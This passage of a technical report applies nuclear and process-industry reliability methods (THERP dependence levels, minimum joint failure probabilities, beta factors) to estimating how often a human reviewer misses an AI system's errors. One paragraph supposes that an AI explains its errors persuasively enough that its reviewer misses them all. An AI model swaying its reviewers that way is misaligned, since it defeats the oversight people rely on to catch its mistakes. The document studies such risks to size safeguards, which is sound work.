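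For pairs in between, analysts can do a quick screening calculation. They list the ways in which the first failure could make the second more likely, cross out those they can justify ignoring, and give each of the others a low, medium or high value. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2022), in *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis*, show the values for a first failure that leaves operators with an unfamiliar situation or a mistaken understanding of it. They are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the values that remain, then

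conditional failure probability = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

With one value, this simplifies to d + (1 − d)b, the same formula as in THERP. In the running example, a value of 0.3 gives a conditional miss rate of 0.37, so 74 of the AI's 200 errors get through. Adding a second influence with a value of 0.1 raises the rate to 0.433 and the number of missed errors to 87.

Anyone claiming credit for independence must still justify it, but separately for each influence. An influence stays in the calculation unless the analyst has grounds to remove it, and an analyst without enough information to choose a value must use the high one. Removing every influence doesn't make the pair fully independent, because a minimum joint probability may still apply. Analysts who want a more refined result can skip the screening values and recalculate the second failure probability from the changed circumstances,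 such as the time left or a more complex task.

### Whether complete dependence is mathematically possible

Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, object that the THERP formulas can break the laws of probability. They take one event with a probability of 0.7 and another with a probability of 0.04. The probability that both occur is at most 0.04 (the upper Fréchet bound), so the probability of the second given the first is at most 0.04/0.7, or about 0.057. The THERP formulas give 1 for complete dependence and 0.088 even for low dependence.

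They mistakenly compare the THERP range for the probability of both events occurring (0.028 to 0.7) with the permissible range for the probability of the second event given the first (0 to 0.057). The permissible range for both events occurring is 0 to 0.04. Their conclusion still holds, since 0.7 is far outside either range.

Herberger and Boring propose measuring dependence on a scale that runs from independence to the highest possible conditional probability, instead of to 1. High dependence is halfway along the scale, intermediate dependence a quarter of the way and low dependence an eighth. In the running example the highest possible value is 1, so their high level matches THERP's. Their other two levels give higher conditional miss rates, 0.325 and 0.21, compared with 0.229 and 0.145 in THERP. They also want analysts to consider negative dependence, as when an operator who has failed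 to start one pump takes more care with the next. Swain and Guttmann left this out because they thought it relatively rare in plants, where people usually cooperate.

For AI review, assuming complete dependence gives a joint failure probability above the Fréchet bound only if the AI errs more often than the reviewer misses errors. If the AI's error rate a is 0.2 and the reviewer's miss rate b is 0.1, the assumption gives 0.2, twice the bound. Whether 0.2 is possible depends on what b means. Herberger and Boring treat the second probability as the event's overall rate, including the occasions when the first event has happened, and the joint probability cannot exceed that rate. Swain and Guttmann start from a basic probability, the rate for a task considered in isolation, which the joint probability can exceed. The reviewer's miss rate, measured on seeded errors, resembles this basic probability.

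A reviewer could miss 10% of seeded errors but all of the AI's own, for instance because the AI explains its errors persuasively. If the AI errs in 20% of outputs, the joint failure probability is then 0.2. An analyst who put the seeded-error rate into the Fréchet formula would report an upper bound of 0.1, half the actual probability. Where the AI's answer may influence the reviewer, complete dependence is the safer assumption.

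Herberger and Boring also show that the formulas are inconsistent when an analyst applies them in both directions, unless the two probabilities are equal. In Swain and Guttmann's figures, for error probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 with high dependence, the joint probability is 0.005 if the more likely error comes first and 0.0005 if it comes second. This causes little trouble when a human reviews the AI's work, because the AI always goes first.

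### The evidence for the THERP levels

Swain and Guttmann chose the values of d by judgement. They first considered spacing the levels on a logarithmic scale, but this gave joint probabilities they thought unrealistically low. They also tried placing the three intermediate levels about a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way from zero to complete dependence, but this made the step from zero to low too large. For two tasks that each fail 1% of the time, that step would have raised the joint probability about 26-fold, compared with sixfold under the final formula. They settled on roughly 5%, 15% and 50% because these gave "believable answers" for the usual range of nuclear plant tasks, and described them as interim values.

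They also expected the new formulas to be more conservative than those in an earlier reactor safety study, which used geometric means. For moderate dependence, that is true only if the second person's basic error probability is below 1/36, or about 3%. The new formula may therefore be more conservative for skilled operators but not for people who fail more often, such as the reviewer in the running example, who misses 10% of errors. For that reviewer, the older method would predict that 63 AI errors get through, compared with 46 under THERP.

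More than four decades later, analysts still use the formulas unchanged. Yang and Park point out that the values of d had no documented technical basis, and that the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. They made a preliminary attempt using records of student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. They chose students because professional operators rarely made errors on the simplified simulator.

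Their method reverses the THERP formula. They counted how often an operator who had failed at one action also failed at a later one, and calculated

d = (conditional failure rate − b) / (1 − b)

Across the eight pairs of actions Yang and Park list, d was about 20%, 25%, 33%, 50%, 53%, 53%, 100% and 100%. Every value is above THERP's figure for moderate dependence, and six are at least twice as high. They conclude that a single level cannot represent such varied dependence. In a preliminary regression, d was lower when the two actions used different areas of the display, which fits the THERP guideline about closeness in space. But it was higher when the actions involved different kinds of mental work, perhaps because diagnosing a problem and then acting on it are phases of one task.

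However, there are too few data to replace the old values. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. One of the 100% values comes from a single operator who failed at the first action and then at the second, and the other comes from two. With one failure in one opportunity, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The list was also limited to pairs with at least one joint failure.

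The baseline is also doubtful. Yang and Park took b = 0.001 from SPAR-H because the students' own failure rates might already reflect dependence on earlier actions. But these students failed far more often than one time in 1,000. In the first pair of actions, the second failed about 53% of the time after the first failed, which gives d = 53%. The second action failed in about a third of all trials, and using that rate as the baseline lowers d to 30%. The true value of d may lie between 30% and 53%, since the overall failure rate could include some dependence.

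Finally, each student performed both actions in a pair, so the results concern one person's successive errors. The dependence could be stronger or weaker when a reviewer checks work done by someone or something else.

### Careful reviewers and rubber stamps

The strongest practical argument for assuming complete dependence is that the assumption is easy to test. If a safety claim still holds when the reviewer misses every AI error, nobody needs to argue about dependence. Kichline and colleagues allow analysts to skip the dependency analysis when setting the second failure probability to 1 doesn't affect the final result. In the running example, a company that could tolerate errors in 3% of outputs would meet that limit without relying on the reviewer. A company with a limit of 0.5% would have to justify moderate dependence or lower, and would know this before gathering evidence.

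Assuming complete dependence by default takes a lot of work when there are many pairs to examine. Thornsbury and colleagues, whose own method searches for credible shared causes of failure, complain that the conventional approach can produce thousands to tens of thousands of combinations, and that the results are often conservative and not worth the effort. This objection is weaker for a review arrangement with one AI and one reviewer, which has only one pair.

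Whaley and Kelly argue that THERP's presumption of dependence suits the small steps within a task, but that separate human failures in an accident sequence are more likely to be independent, so analysts should have to justify assuming dependence between them. Reviewing AI output is more like the small steps, because the reviewer examines the same item, usually with the AI's answer in view, and may receive no new information that would expose a mistake. Their argument for presuming independence applies better to safeguards that operate later and on different information, such as a customer complaint or a bank reconciliation.

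A more serious objection is that assuming complete dependence gives a careful reviewer the same score as one who approves everything without reading it. Under that assumption, both let through 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, and better training would not change the estimate. Assuming high dependence creates a milder version of the same problem, because cutting the miss rate on seeded errors from 10% to 1% lowers the number of AI errors that get through only from 110 to 101. At low dependence, the same improvement would lower it from 29 to 12.

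Assuming complete dependence gives no weight to a test with seeded errors, which is the most readily available evidence of a reviewer's care. This weakens the defence that a careful reviewer can produce evidence while one who approves everything has none. A reviewer who catches 90% of seeded errors has shown diligence and competence, even if they would still miss some of the AI's own errors. An analyst can credit this result without assuming independence by choosing an intermediate level of dependence, which combines the test result with an allowance for shared failure.

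Complete dependence is therefore a reasonable first test of a safety claim, but a poor final estimate for a reviewer who has the source material and a good record of catching seeded errors. The obvious weaker assumption to try next is high dependence. For the reviewer in the running example, that assumption is conservative only if they catch at least 45% of the AI's own errors, which neither a seeded-error test nor the simulator data can establish.

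## Fixed limits on the credit given to human action

Even after choosing a degree of dependence, an analyst can include only the causes of failure that somebody has thought of. People sometimes fail for reasons that appear in no model, such as sudden illness or a mistake in their instructions. Multiplying enough small probabilities together eventually gives a figure too low to account for such causes. Some engineers therefore set a minimum probability of failure, and use it whenever the calculated figure is lower.

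Process engineers, who run chemical plants and fuel depots, mostly cap the credit given to one person's action. Nuclear analysts more often set a floor on the probability that several human actions all fail.

### The tenfold cap on responding to an alarm

Suppose an alarm sounds when a fuel tank is nearly full, and an operator must then stop the pump. Analysts normally credit this response with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, which assumes it fails one time in ten. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the UK safety regulator, gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly. It allows a probability as low as 0.01 only for companies that take exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

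IEC 61511, the international standard for instrumented safety systems in the process industries, sets the firmest limit. Analysts may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction if an alarm reaches the operator through the plant's basic process control system, meaning the equipment and people that keep levels, pressures and temperatures within their normal range. The UK's Process Safety Leadership Group applied this rule to fuel depots in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), published after the Buncefield depot explosion.

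A related limit in the standard helps explain the number's purpose. Analysts may not assume that an ordinary control system, including the operators who respond to its alarms, has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. According to the Process Safety Leadership Group, the limit applies even if the plant's own records appear to show better performance. It separates systems that a company designs and manages to the standard from those that it does not. Engineers may make small changes to ordinary control software without the checks that a safety system requires, so a good record is weak evidence of how the system will perform after its next change. Similarly, if an organisation updates its AI model without retesting its reviewers, their earlier results are weak evidence of how they will perform with the new model.

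The tenfold cap is therefore a threshold for closer scrutiny more than a measurement of human ability. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for its inspectors, treats an alarm and its operator together as a safety instrumented system when the claimed risk reduction is more than tenfold. The company must then meet the full standard. Under EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems that HSE summarises, companies making these larger claims should also state and verify the performance they expect from operators.

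How much credit companies should give alarms is disputed. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) describes the case for giving more credit to an alarm that has its own sensors, its own panel and certified logic, but reports that many designers are uncomfortable with such claims. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found that some companies give alarms no credit, while others allow credit for reducing risk by a factor of up to 100. The Process Improvement Institute's *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026) attributes some of the reluctance to prejudice against relying on people, and notes that two standard handbooks on layer of protection analysis permit it.

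The number also reflects rounding. In its simple form, layer of protection analysis works in powers of ten, so the smallest credit above zero is a factor of ten, and an operator who fails one time in 50 gets the same credit as one who fails one time in ten. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking whether an alarm response deserves one such credit. Claims for two credits are left to other methods.

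The factor of ten has to account for failures of the equipment as well as the operator. If the operator fails 10% of the time and the alarm or the pump switch fails 2% of the time, the whole response fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.118. The risk reduction is then about 8.5, so a 10% operator failure rate is too high for the full credit.

### What the cap leaves out

Applied to a reviewer, a tenfold cap gives

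joint failure probability = a × max(b, 0.1)

For the reviewer in the running example, who misses 10% of seeded errors, the capped estimate is 0.002, the same as the independence product. For a reviewer who misses 1%, the estimate is also 0.002, ten times the independence product of 0.0002. The pessimism factor is 0.1/b for reviewers whose miss rate b is below 10%, and 1 for everyone else.

The cap does not account for dependence. In the earlier example in which the AI's answer influenced the reviewer, half of the AI's errors got through and the joint failure probability was 0.01, five times the capped estimate. Process engineers address this by checking for independence first. The Process Safety Leadership Group considers an operator who normally controls the filling of a tank. The analyst can give credit for the operator's response to a separate high-level alarm if the automatic gauge fails,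 but may have to give none if the operator has already failed to stop the filling at the right level.

A company that applied the factor of ten without this first step would be following only half of the convention. A separate question is whether a tenfold credit is appropriate for a person reviewing AI output.

### The floor under several human failures

An accident at a nuclear plant may require three or four human failures. If each has a probability of 0.01 and the analyst judges them independent, three together have a probability of one in a million, and four have a probability of one in 100 million.

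In *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, published by the NRC as NUREG-1792, Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues (2005) suggest that the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not fall below about 1 in 100,000. They consider it hard to rule out unusual events, such as a heart attack, that would defeat several actions at once. The combined probability may need to be higher than this floor, but an analyst who can justify a lower figure may use it.

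The floor matters mainly when an analyst has found little or no dependence. If an analyst treats three failures as independent, and each has a basic probability of 0.01, their combined probability is one in a million, which the floor raises to 1 in 100,000. With low dependence in the THERP scheme, the combined probability is 0.01 × 0.0595 × 0.0595, or about 1 in 28,000, which is already above the floor.

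Much higher minimums apply at the start of an analysis, when the analyst is deciding which failures need detailed study. The NRC guidance recommends probabilities generally no lower than 0.1 for one human failure and 0.05 for several together. Analysts then replace these rough values with detailed estimates for the failures that contribute most to the risk.

The floor applies only to the human part of the accident. Analysts still multiply it by the frequency of the event that starts the accident and by the probabilities of any equipment failures. In a review of AI output, the AI's error corresponds to the starting event, so an equivalent floor would apply to the probability that every reviewer misses it. If each reviewer missed 10% of errors and their misses were independent, five reviewers would reach a floor of 1 in 100,000 exactly. The floor would affect the result only if a sixth were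 added.

Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, support the premise behind the floor with evidence from real accidents, though they object to its indiscriminate use. They cite a review of 35 events at nuclear plants, most of which involved six to twelve individually insignificant failures. In another event, a worker bumped a breaker and cut power to some instruments, which complicated the emergency. Risk models generally leave out such distractions. These events are good evidence that unmodelled causes exist, but they do not show how often such causes would defeat every human action in a sequence, which is what the floor is supposed to represent.

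### Six utilities and their limits

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is a non-profit organisation whose members generate most of the electricity in the United States. When it asked utilities how they used minimum values, six replied, one of them separately for each of two plants. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) gives their answers:

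| Utility | Minimum for one human failure | Minimum for several together |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 on paper, 1 in 1,000 in practice | None |
| B | None | None, but extra checks below 1 in 100 million |
| C | None | None |
| D, first plant | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million within 24 hours, 1 in 2 million for later actions with further cues, none if independent |
| D, second plant | None | 1 in 100,000 under 12 hours, 1 in 1 million near 12 hours, none for two selected scenarios |
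| E | None | 1 in 1 million under 15 hours, 1 in 2 million beyond |
| F | 1 in 100,000 | At one plant, 1 in 100,000 for two failures and 1 in 1 million for three or four; 1 in 1 million at the others |

Among the plants that set a minimum for the combined probability of failures, the values differ by a factor of up to 20. Utility A has the strictest limit on single failures but none on combinations, so three independent failures at its practical minimum would have a combined probability of one in a billion.

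The limits on single failures made little difference. At four of utility F's plants, analysts applied the minimum to only 3 of 253 human failures, because the usual methods seldom produce probabilities that low for a single action. The limits on combined failures had somewhat more effect.

### EPRI's proposed values

EPRI proposed minimum failure probabilities that vary with the circumstances, rather than a single number. For one simple action, the minimum is 1 in 10,000 if time is short or the crew might be distracted. It falls to 1 in 100,000 for a well-practised action with plenty of time and few distractions, and to 1 in a million under conditions so favourable that failure is almost inconceivable. For several failures together, the minimum is 1 in 100,000 if dependence is low and 1 in a million if it is very low.

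If the failures are independent, EPRI sets no minimum. To count as independent, the actions must serve different safety functions and take place at different times, and the crew must have succeeded at something in between. EPRI requires this success because it shows that the crew has regained a correct understanding of the plant. It also partly addresses the worry about heart attacks, because a crew that has just completed a task is evidently still able to work. But an unmodelled problem could still arise afterwards, so the exemption gives up some of the protection that the NRC's floor provides.

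EPRI chose these values rather than deriving them from observations of how often people fail. It chose 1 in 10,000 because this is somewhat lower than the typical failure probability of the equipment. With a higher value, the assumed human failure could far outweigh the equipment failures in the results. It chose 1 in 100,000 as a value between the other two. EPRI acknowledges that no model can supply a probability for unknown causes, so analysts must rely on assumptions and expert judgement. It reviewed several earlier limits and concluded that "none is grounded on objective evidence".

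Those earlier limits include the human performance limiting values in NARA, a British method for estimating human error. Analysts apply them whenever a calculation gives a very low probability, and choose among several values according to the conditions. Like the floor, their stated purpose is to allow for events that analysts cannot foresee.

EPRI also wanted its values to correct estimates that were too high. In some accidents at boiling-water reactors, the crew has tens of hours to start cooling a pool of water that absorbs the reactor's heat. Typical calculations give a probability of about 1 in 100,000 that the crew fails to do so. EPRI considered this too high for a simple, well-practised task, and suggested using 1 in a million or arguing that the probability is negligible. A minimum value used this way lowers the estimated risk, so it is no longer a conservative convention. EPRI had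 doubts about this use.

### Attempts to base minimum values on data

Later guidance on SPAR-H tried to quantify the heart attack example. It supported a minimum of 1 in 100,000 partly with the rate of cardiac deaths among men in their 40s and 50s, about one per million hours, which gives a probability of 1 in 100,000 over ten hours. But a control room has several operators, and the others may still be able to act if one collapses. Cardiac death is also only one of many causes that the models omit, so its rate doesn't measure how common those causes are in total.

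A more ambitious attempt used records of 107 simulated emergencies from 2017 to 2019, about 39 hours in all. Researchers looked for a type of error that most methods leave out, in which operators use equipment their procedure does not mention. They found two cases that affected plant safety. One crew wrongly stopped a pump that was injecting cooling water, and another opened a release valve connected to a damaged steam generator.

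From these cases the researchers estimated a basic rate of 0.00044 errors per minute. The rate was 26 times higher when an inexperienced crew also faced conflicting goals. They then allowed for three chances to correct the error: a colleague might notice it, a technical adviser might detect it during regular checks, or the next shift might find it. They put the probabilities that these chances fail at 0.5, 0.05 and 0.034. For a simple task that takes 30 minutes, with more than eight hours to spare, the calculation is

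0.00044 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.034 × 30 = 0.000011

or roughly 1 in 90,000.

This estimate is very close to the customary floor, but the agreement depends heavily on the corrections, which together reduce the estimate more than a thousandfold. The figure for the technical adviser is a judgement taken from THERP's dependence levels. With less than eight hours to spare, the crew cannot count on a new shift, and the minimum for the same 30-minute task is then about 1 in 3,000, far above any of the combined limits the utilities used.

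The error rates are also very uncertain because only two errors occurred in 2,362 minutes. The two published rates correspond to one error each, in about 2,270 minutes under ordinary conditions and in about 90 minutes for inexperienced crews with conflicting goals. A 95% confidence interval for a rate based on one event runs from about a fortieth of the estimate to more than five times it. The researchers also assumed that each such error directly causes the crew's task to fail, and they described their data as too sparse for a convincing conclusion. The study is compatible with a minimum of 1 in 100,000, but equally with one several times higher or many times lower.

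### Replacing a low result or adding to it

An analyst who uses a floor replaces any result below the limit with the limit itself. MERMOS, a French method for estimating human error, adds an allowance for unknown causes to every result:

failure probability = sum of the probabilities of identified failure scenarios + residual probability

According to EPRI, the residual is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 in practice. The table compares the two approaches, using 1 in 100,000 for both the floor and the residual.

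| Calculated probability | Result with a floor | Result with a residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00101 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |

Using a floor and adding a residual give results that never differ by more than a factor of two, but the residual fits the argument about unknown causes better. A heart attack is no less likely to disable a crew that makes frequent ordinary mistakes. An analyst who uses a floor ignores unknown causes once the known ones exceed the limit, whereas one who adds a residual always counts them.

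If better training lowers the calculated probability from 0.00001 to 0.000001, the result stays the same with a floor but falls by almost half with a residual, although it can never fall below 0.00001.

Adding a residual to a reviewer's miss rate, b, is almost the same as assuming a very small degree of dependence, d. If d is 0.00001, the formula d + (1 − d)b gives about b + 0.00001. THERP's low level of dependence sets d at 0.05, which is 5,000 times larger. A residual of the size used in MERMOS can therefore allow for rare, unforeseen events, but it would be far too small to cover an AI's ordinary influence on its reviewer.

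### Side effects of a floor

The NRC's 2005 guidance allows exceptions, and EPRI suggests that its floor may have been meant as a prompt to recheck very low results for overlooked dependence. Many people still treated the floor as absolute. In 2006, the foreword to NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* stated that an analysis might not need to satisfy every good practice, and reports in this series are not legally binding. But by 2010, according to EPRI, people widely believed that regulators expected a floor on combined probabilities.

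The floor then began to affect regulatory decisions. The NRC grades problems at nuclear plants by risk, from green through white and yellow to red. EPRI reports that a floor of 1 in 100,000 turned some findings of very low risk into white ones. The grade of these findings depended on an assumed number instead of anything known about the plant. The difficulty was greatest for events at reactors that were already shut down, where safety usually depends more on the operators and human action may have helped to cause the event.

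A floor can also make a model count the same cause more than once. Presley and colleagues consider two accident sequences that begin with the same event. In one, the crew fails at actions 1, 2 and 3, and in the other at actions 1, 2 and 4. If a floor of 1 in 100,000 applies to both sequences, the model adds the two probabilities and gets 2 in 100,000. But if the floor represents a heart attack that would prevent all four actions, the correct total is 1 in 100,000. With 50 such sequences, the model could count the same heart attack 50 times.

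The floor can also distort rankings of risk, because a sequence with two or three chances to recover from an error can end up with the same human failure probability as one with four or five. Plant managers use these rankings to decide what to emphasise in training, so they may give too much attention to accidents that the plant is well equipped to handle. The NRC guidance that proposes the floor also warns that overly conservative values can direct attention to the wrong human actions.

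EPRI notes that the distortion depends on the plant's design. Some European plants have an additional set of safety systems in a protected bunker, so ordinary failures contribute little to their calculated risk. Minimum values and common-cause failures are then likely to dominate the results, so the estimated risk can reflect the analysts' assumptions more than it would for a less protected plant.

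A floor also gives no guidance on what to improve. A plant can replace a gauge or change the training if an analysis shows that crews misread the gauge, but it cannot tell what to change if most of the estimated risk comes from unspecified causes. An organisation that added AI reviewers until a floor determined its estimate would have the same problem. It would know that more reviewers would not lower the estimate, but not whether to give the existing ones better source material or more time.

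These objections are persuasive reasons not to use a floor as a best estimate. They do not show that a calculated probability of one in a billion for several human failures is believable, and Presley and colleagues accept that methods can produce figures that are too low. It is difficult to express doubt about such figures without pretending to know how far off they are.

### Asking at what value the decision would change

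EPRI suggests first calculating how high the human failure probability would have to be to change the decision, rather than first choosing a minimum. The analyst then considers whether a value that high is reasonable.

For example, suppose that a fault occurs once in 100 years and damages the reactor only if three human actions then fail. The analyst calculates a combined probability of 1 in 10 million for the three failures, and the sequence may cause damage at most once in a million years. The critical value for the combined probability is therefore 1 in 10,000. A floor of 1 in 100,000 would raise the estimate a hundredfold but leave it below the critical value, so there is no need to argue about the floor.

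If the fault occurs every year, the critical value falls to one in a million. The calculated probability still meets the requirement, but the floor would put the risk at ten times the limit. The analyst then has to explain why the crew would fail at all three actions less than once in a million times.

Presley and colleagues developed this idea into a procedure. The analyst first evaluates the decision using the best available estimates and no floor, then tests it by applying a floor, such as 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, to the probability of every combination of human failures. Presley and colleagues admit that neither value has any particular technical basis. If the decision stays the same, the analysis can stop. If it changes, the analyst identifies the accident sequences responsible and describes how the crew would respond to each, including what would guard against possible shared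 causes of failure. EPRI's 2025 method for analysing dependence nevertheless retains a floor.

For AI review, the critical conditional miss rate is the highest acceptable joint failure probability divided by the AI error rate. In the running example, a limit of 0.5% gives 0.005/0.02 = 0.25. The company must then judge whether this reviewer could miss a quarter of the AI's errors, and a sample of the reviewer's past decisions could provide evidence. If the limit were 1 in 100,000, the critical rate would be 0.0005. The company would then have to argue that the reviewer catches at least 1,999 of every 2,000 AI errors, a claim few organisations could support.

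The weakness of this approach is that unknown causes are difficult to argue about. An analyst can explain why a crew would recover from a misread gauge, but not why it would recover from a problem that nobody has imagined. The most convincing accounts therefore rely on protections that work against many causes. Presley and colleagues mention long periods with few interruptions, people with an independent view of the situation, and clear signals that recur while there is still time to act. A second reviewer who works only from the source documents would be another such protection.

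## Beta factors and minimum shares of common-cause failure

A floor on human error is a fixed number, however reliable the people involved usually are. Engineers who combine valves, sensors and computers more often use a proportion. They assume that some share of each component's failures, called the beta factor, comes from causes that also disable its partner, such as a bad batch of parts or a technician who miscalibrates both gauges. Analysts can argue for a small beta factor, but under the usual methods it can't be zero.

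K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in the nuclear industry in the mid-1970s. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. It requires only one number beyond the component's failure rate.

### Two identical channels

Suppose that either of two identical valves can shut off a pipe, and that each fails to close with probability p. Engineers call each valve a channel. If a share β of each valve's failures comes from causes that always disable both, the probability of a shared failure is

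c = β × p

The valves can also fail for reasons of their own. When no shared failure occurs, each valve must fail with probability (p − c)/(1 − c) to bring its total failure probability to p. If these separate failures are independent, both valves fail with probability

c + (p − c)² / (1 − c)

The second term cannot be negative, so the joint failure probability is never below βp, however good the valves are. It follows that adding the second valve reduces the risk by a factor of at most 1/β. With a beta of 0.1, the limit is tenfold:

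| Failure probability of one valve | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, with β = 0.1 | Risk reduction from second valve | Pessimism factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 | 9.3 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 9.9 | 101 |

Safety valves stand idle most of the time, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test. For this case, Rausand and Lundteigen give the approximate average probability that both valves are out of action as

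((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and τ is the time between tests. A single valve is out of action with average probability λτ/2, and squaring that gives (λτ)²/4. The formula divides by 3 instead because both valves are most likely to be broken just before a test. This is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee found in software, with time since the last test taking the place of difficulty.

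The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through a system that closes two valves when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. With yearly tests and a beta of 10%, both valves fail on about 0.00105 of demands, and shared causes account for about 90% of these failures. At the same failure rates, one valve alone would fail on about 0.0095 of demands, so the second valve reduces the risk ninefold. With a beta of zero, it would reduce the risk nearly eightyfold.

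The basic beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the common-cause term is therefore the same whether a system needs one working channel out of two or two out of three. Adding a third identical valve would give no protection against shared causes.

### How IEC 61508-6 sets beta

Few plants have enough failure records to calculate their own beta, so engineers often use a checklist. The best known is in Annex D of part 6 of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. The 2010 edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), describes Annex D as a method for quantifying hardware-related failures. Rausand and Lundteigen count its 37 questions by subject:

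| Defence against shared failure | Questions |
|---|---|
| Separation of the channels | 5 |
| Diversity and redundancy | 9 |
| Complexity, maturity of the design and experience with it | 6 |
| Analysis and feedback of data | 3 |
| Procedures and human interface | 8 |
| Competence, training and safety culture | 2 |
| Environmental control | 3 |
| Environmental testing | 1 |

Each question is whether a particular defence is in place. For example, the channels might have separate cable routes, or sensors that work on different physical principles. A "yes" earns points in two columns, and a "no" earns nothing. The analyst adds up both columns and converts the total into a beta. For faults that the system's automatic self-tests can detect, a separate calculation gives extra weight to one column. The conversion for a pair of channels is:

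| Total score | Beta for logic (the computer that decides) | Beta for sensors and final elements such as valves |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

Even a pair with every defence in place therefore has a beta of 0.5% or 1%, which limits the credit for the second channel to a factor of 200 or 100. Analysts adjust beta for larger groups. If two out of three channels must work, they multiply it by 1.5, because any two failures would disable the system. In the 61508 Association's example, this adjustment lowers the whole system's risk reduction from 777 to 717.

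An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, allows a wider range of betas. Analysts grade eight factors, such as separation, training and procedures, on a five-point scale. With the weights that Rausand and Lundteigen reproduce, beta ranges from 0.1% if every factor gets the best grade to 30% if every factor gets the worst.

Rausand and Lundteigen criticise the IEC checklist for ambiguous questions and unexplained scores. They also object that improving one or two defences may leave beta unchanged. For instance, a plant that raised its score from 71 to 119 would stay in the same band. In *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024) add that nobody can extend the checklist consistently without knowing where the scores came from. They propose adding 33 questions, mostly about human factors and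 programmable controllers, and using a different scale. The maximum beta would be 10% for an organisation with a strong safety culture, 20% for a moderate one and 30% for a poor one, and the minimum in each case would be a tenth of the maximum.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is a draft third edition of part 6 of the standard. National committees finished voting on it in June 2025. A standards catalogue lists it as unpublished, with a publication date of October 2026, so the 2010 edition still appears to be current. The draft adds ways to estimate beta for circuit boards and complex semiconductors, but its Annex D still covers only hardware-related failures.

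### Field data from oil and gas installations

In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF compared assumed beta factors with operating experience. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, using the written descriptions and discussions with operating staff to decide which failures shared a cause. The table covers dangerous failures that automatic checks did not detect.

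| Equipment | Dangerous failures | Of these, in common-cause events | Suggested beta | Beta in 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

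The new values are two to four times the handbook's. All exceed 10%, the highest value Annex D assigns to a pair of sensors or valves with hardly any defences. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. They note that the betas previously available to the industry came mostly from expert judgement and nuclear plants.

Across all seven groups, 211 of the 795 failures, or 27%, belonged to common-cause events. The suggested betas are lower than this raw share. Some gap is expected, because an event that disables five valves out of fifty will usually spare at least one of any given pair. For certain types of equipment, some installations recorded no common-cause events while others recorded a great many, so an average beta could be badly wrong for a particular site.

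In contrast, *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) argues that the IEC method often gives conservative estimates, which lead to unnecessary safety features. The SINTEF data are strong evidence against this for oil and gas equipment. The 61508 Association reports that engineers typically use the most conservative betas without a proper evaluation, but even those betas are lower than all seven of SINTEF's values.

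Govardhan Rao's railway data do support a different criticism of the checklist. Of its 37 questions, 20 concern physical design, but operational factors caused most of the shared failures.

### Absolute limits in UK nuclear regulation

Because beta is a proportion, the shared part shrinks as the channels improve. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, with a beta of 1%, would fail together about once in 90,000. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in the UK, would normally reject that claim. It sets absolute limits on what a licensee may claim:

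| Basis of the claim | Lowest failure probability per demand |
|---|---|
| Redundant channels without diversity | 1 in 10,000, exceptionally 1 in 100,000 |
| One computer-based safety system, with a full justification | 1 in 10,000 |
| One computer-based safety system, without a robust justification | About 0.3 |
| Several low-integrity computer-based systems taken together | About 0.1 |

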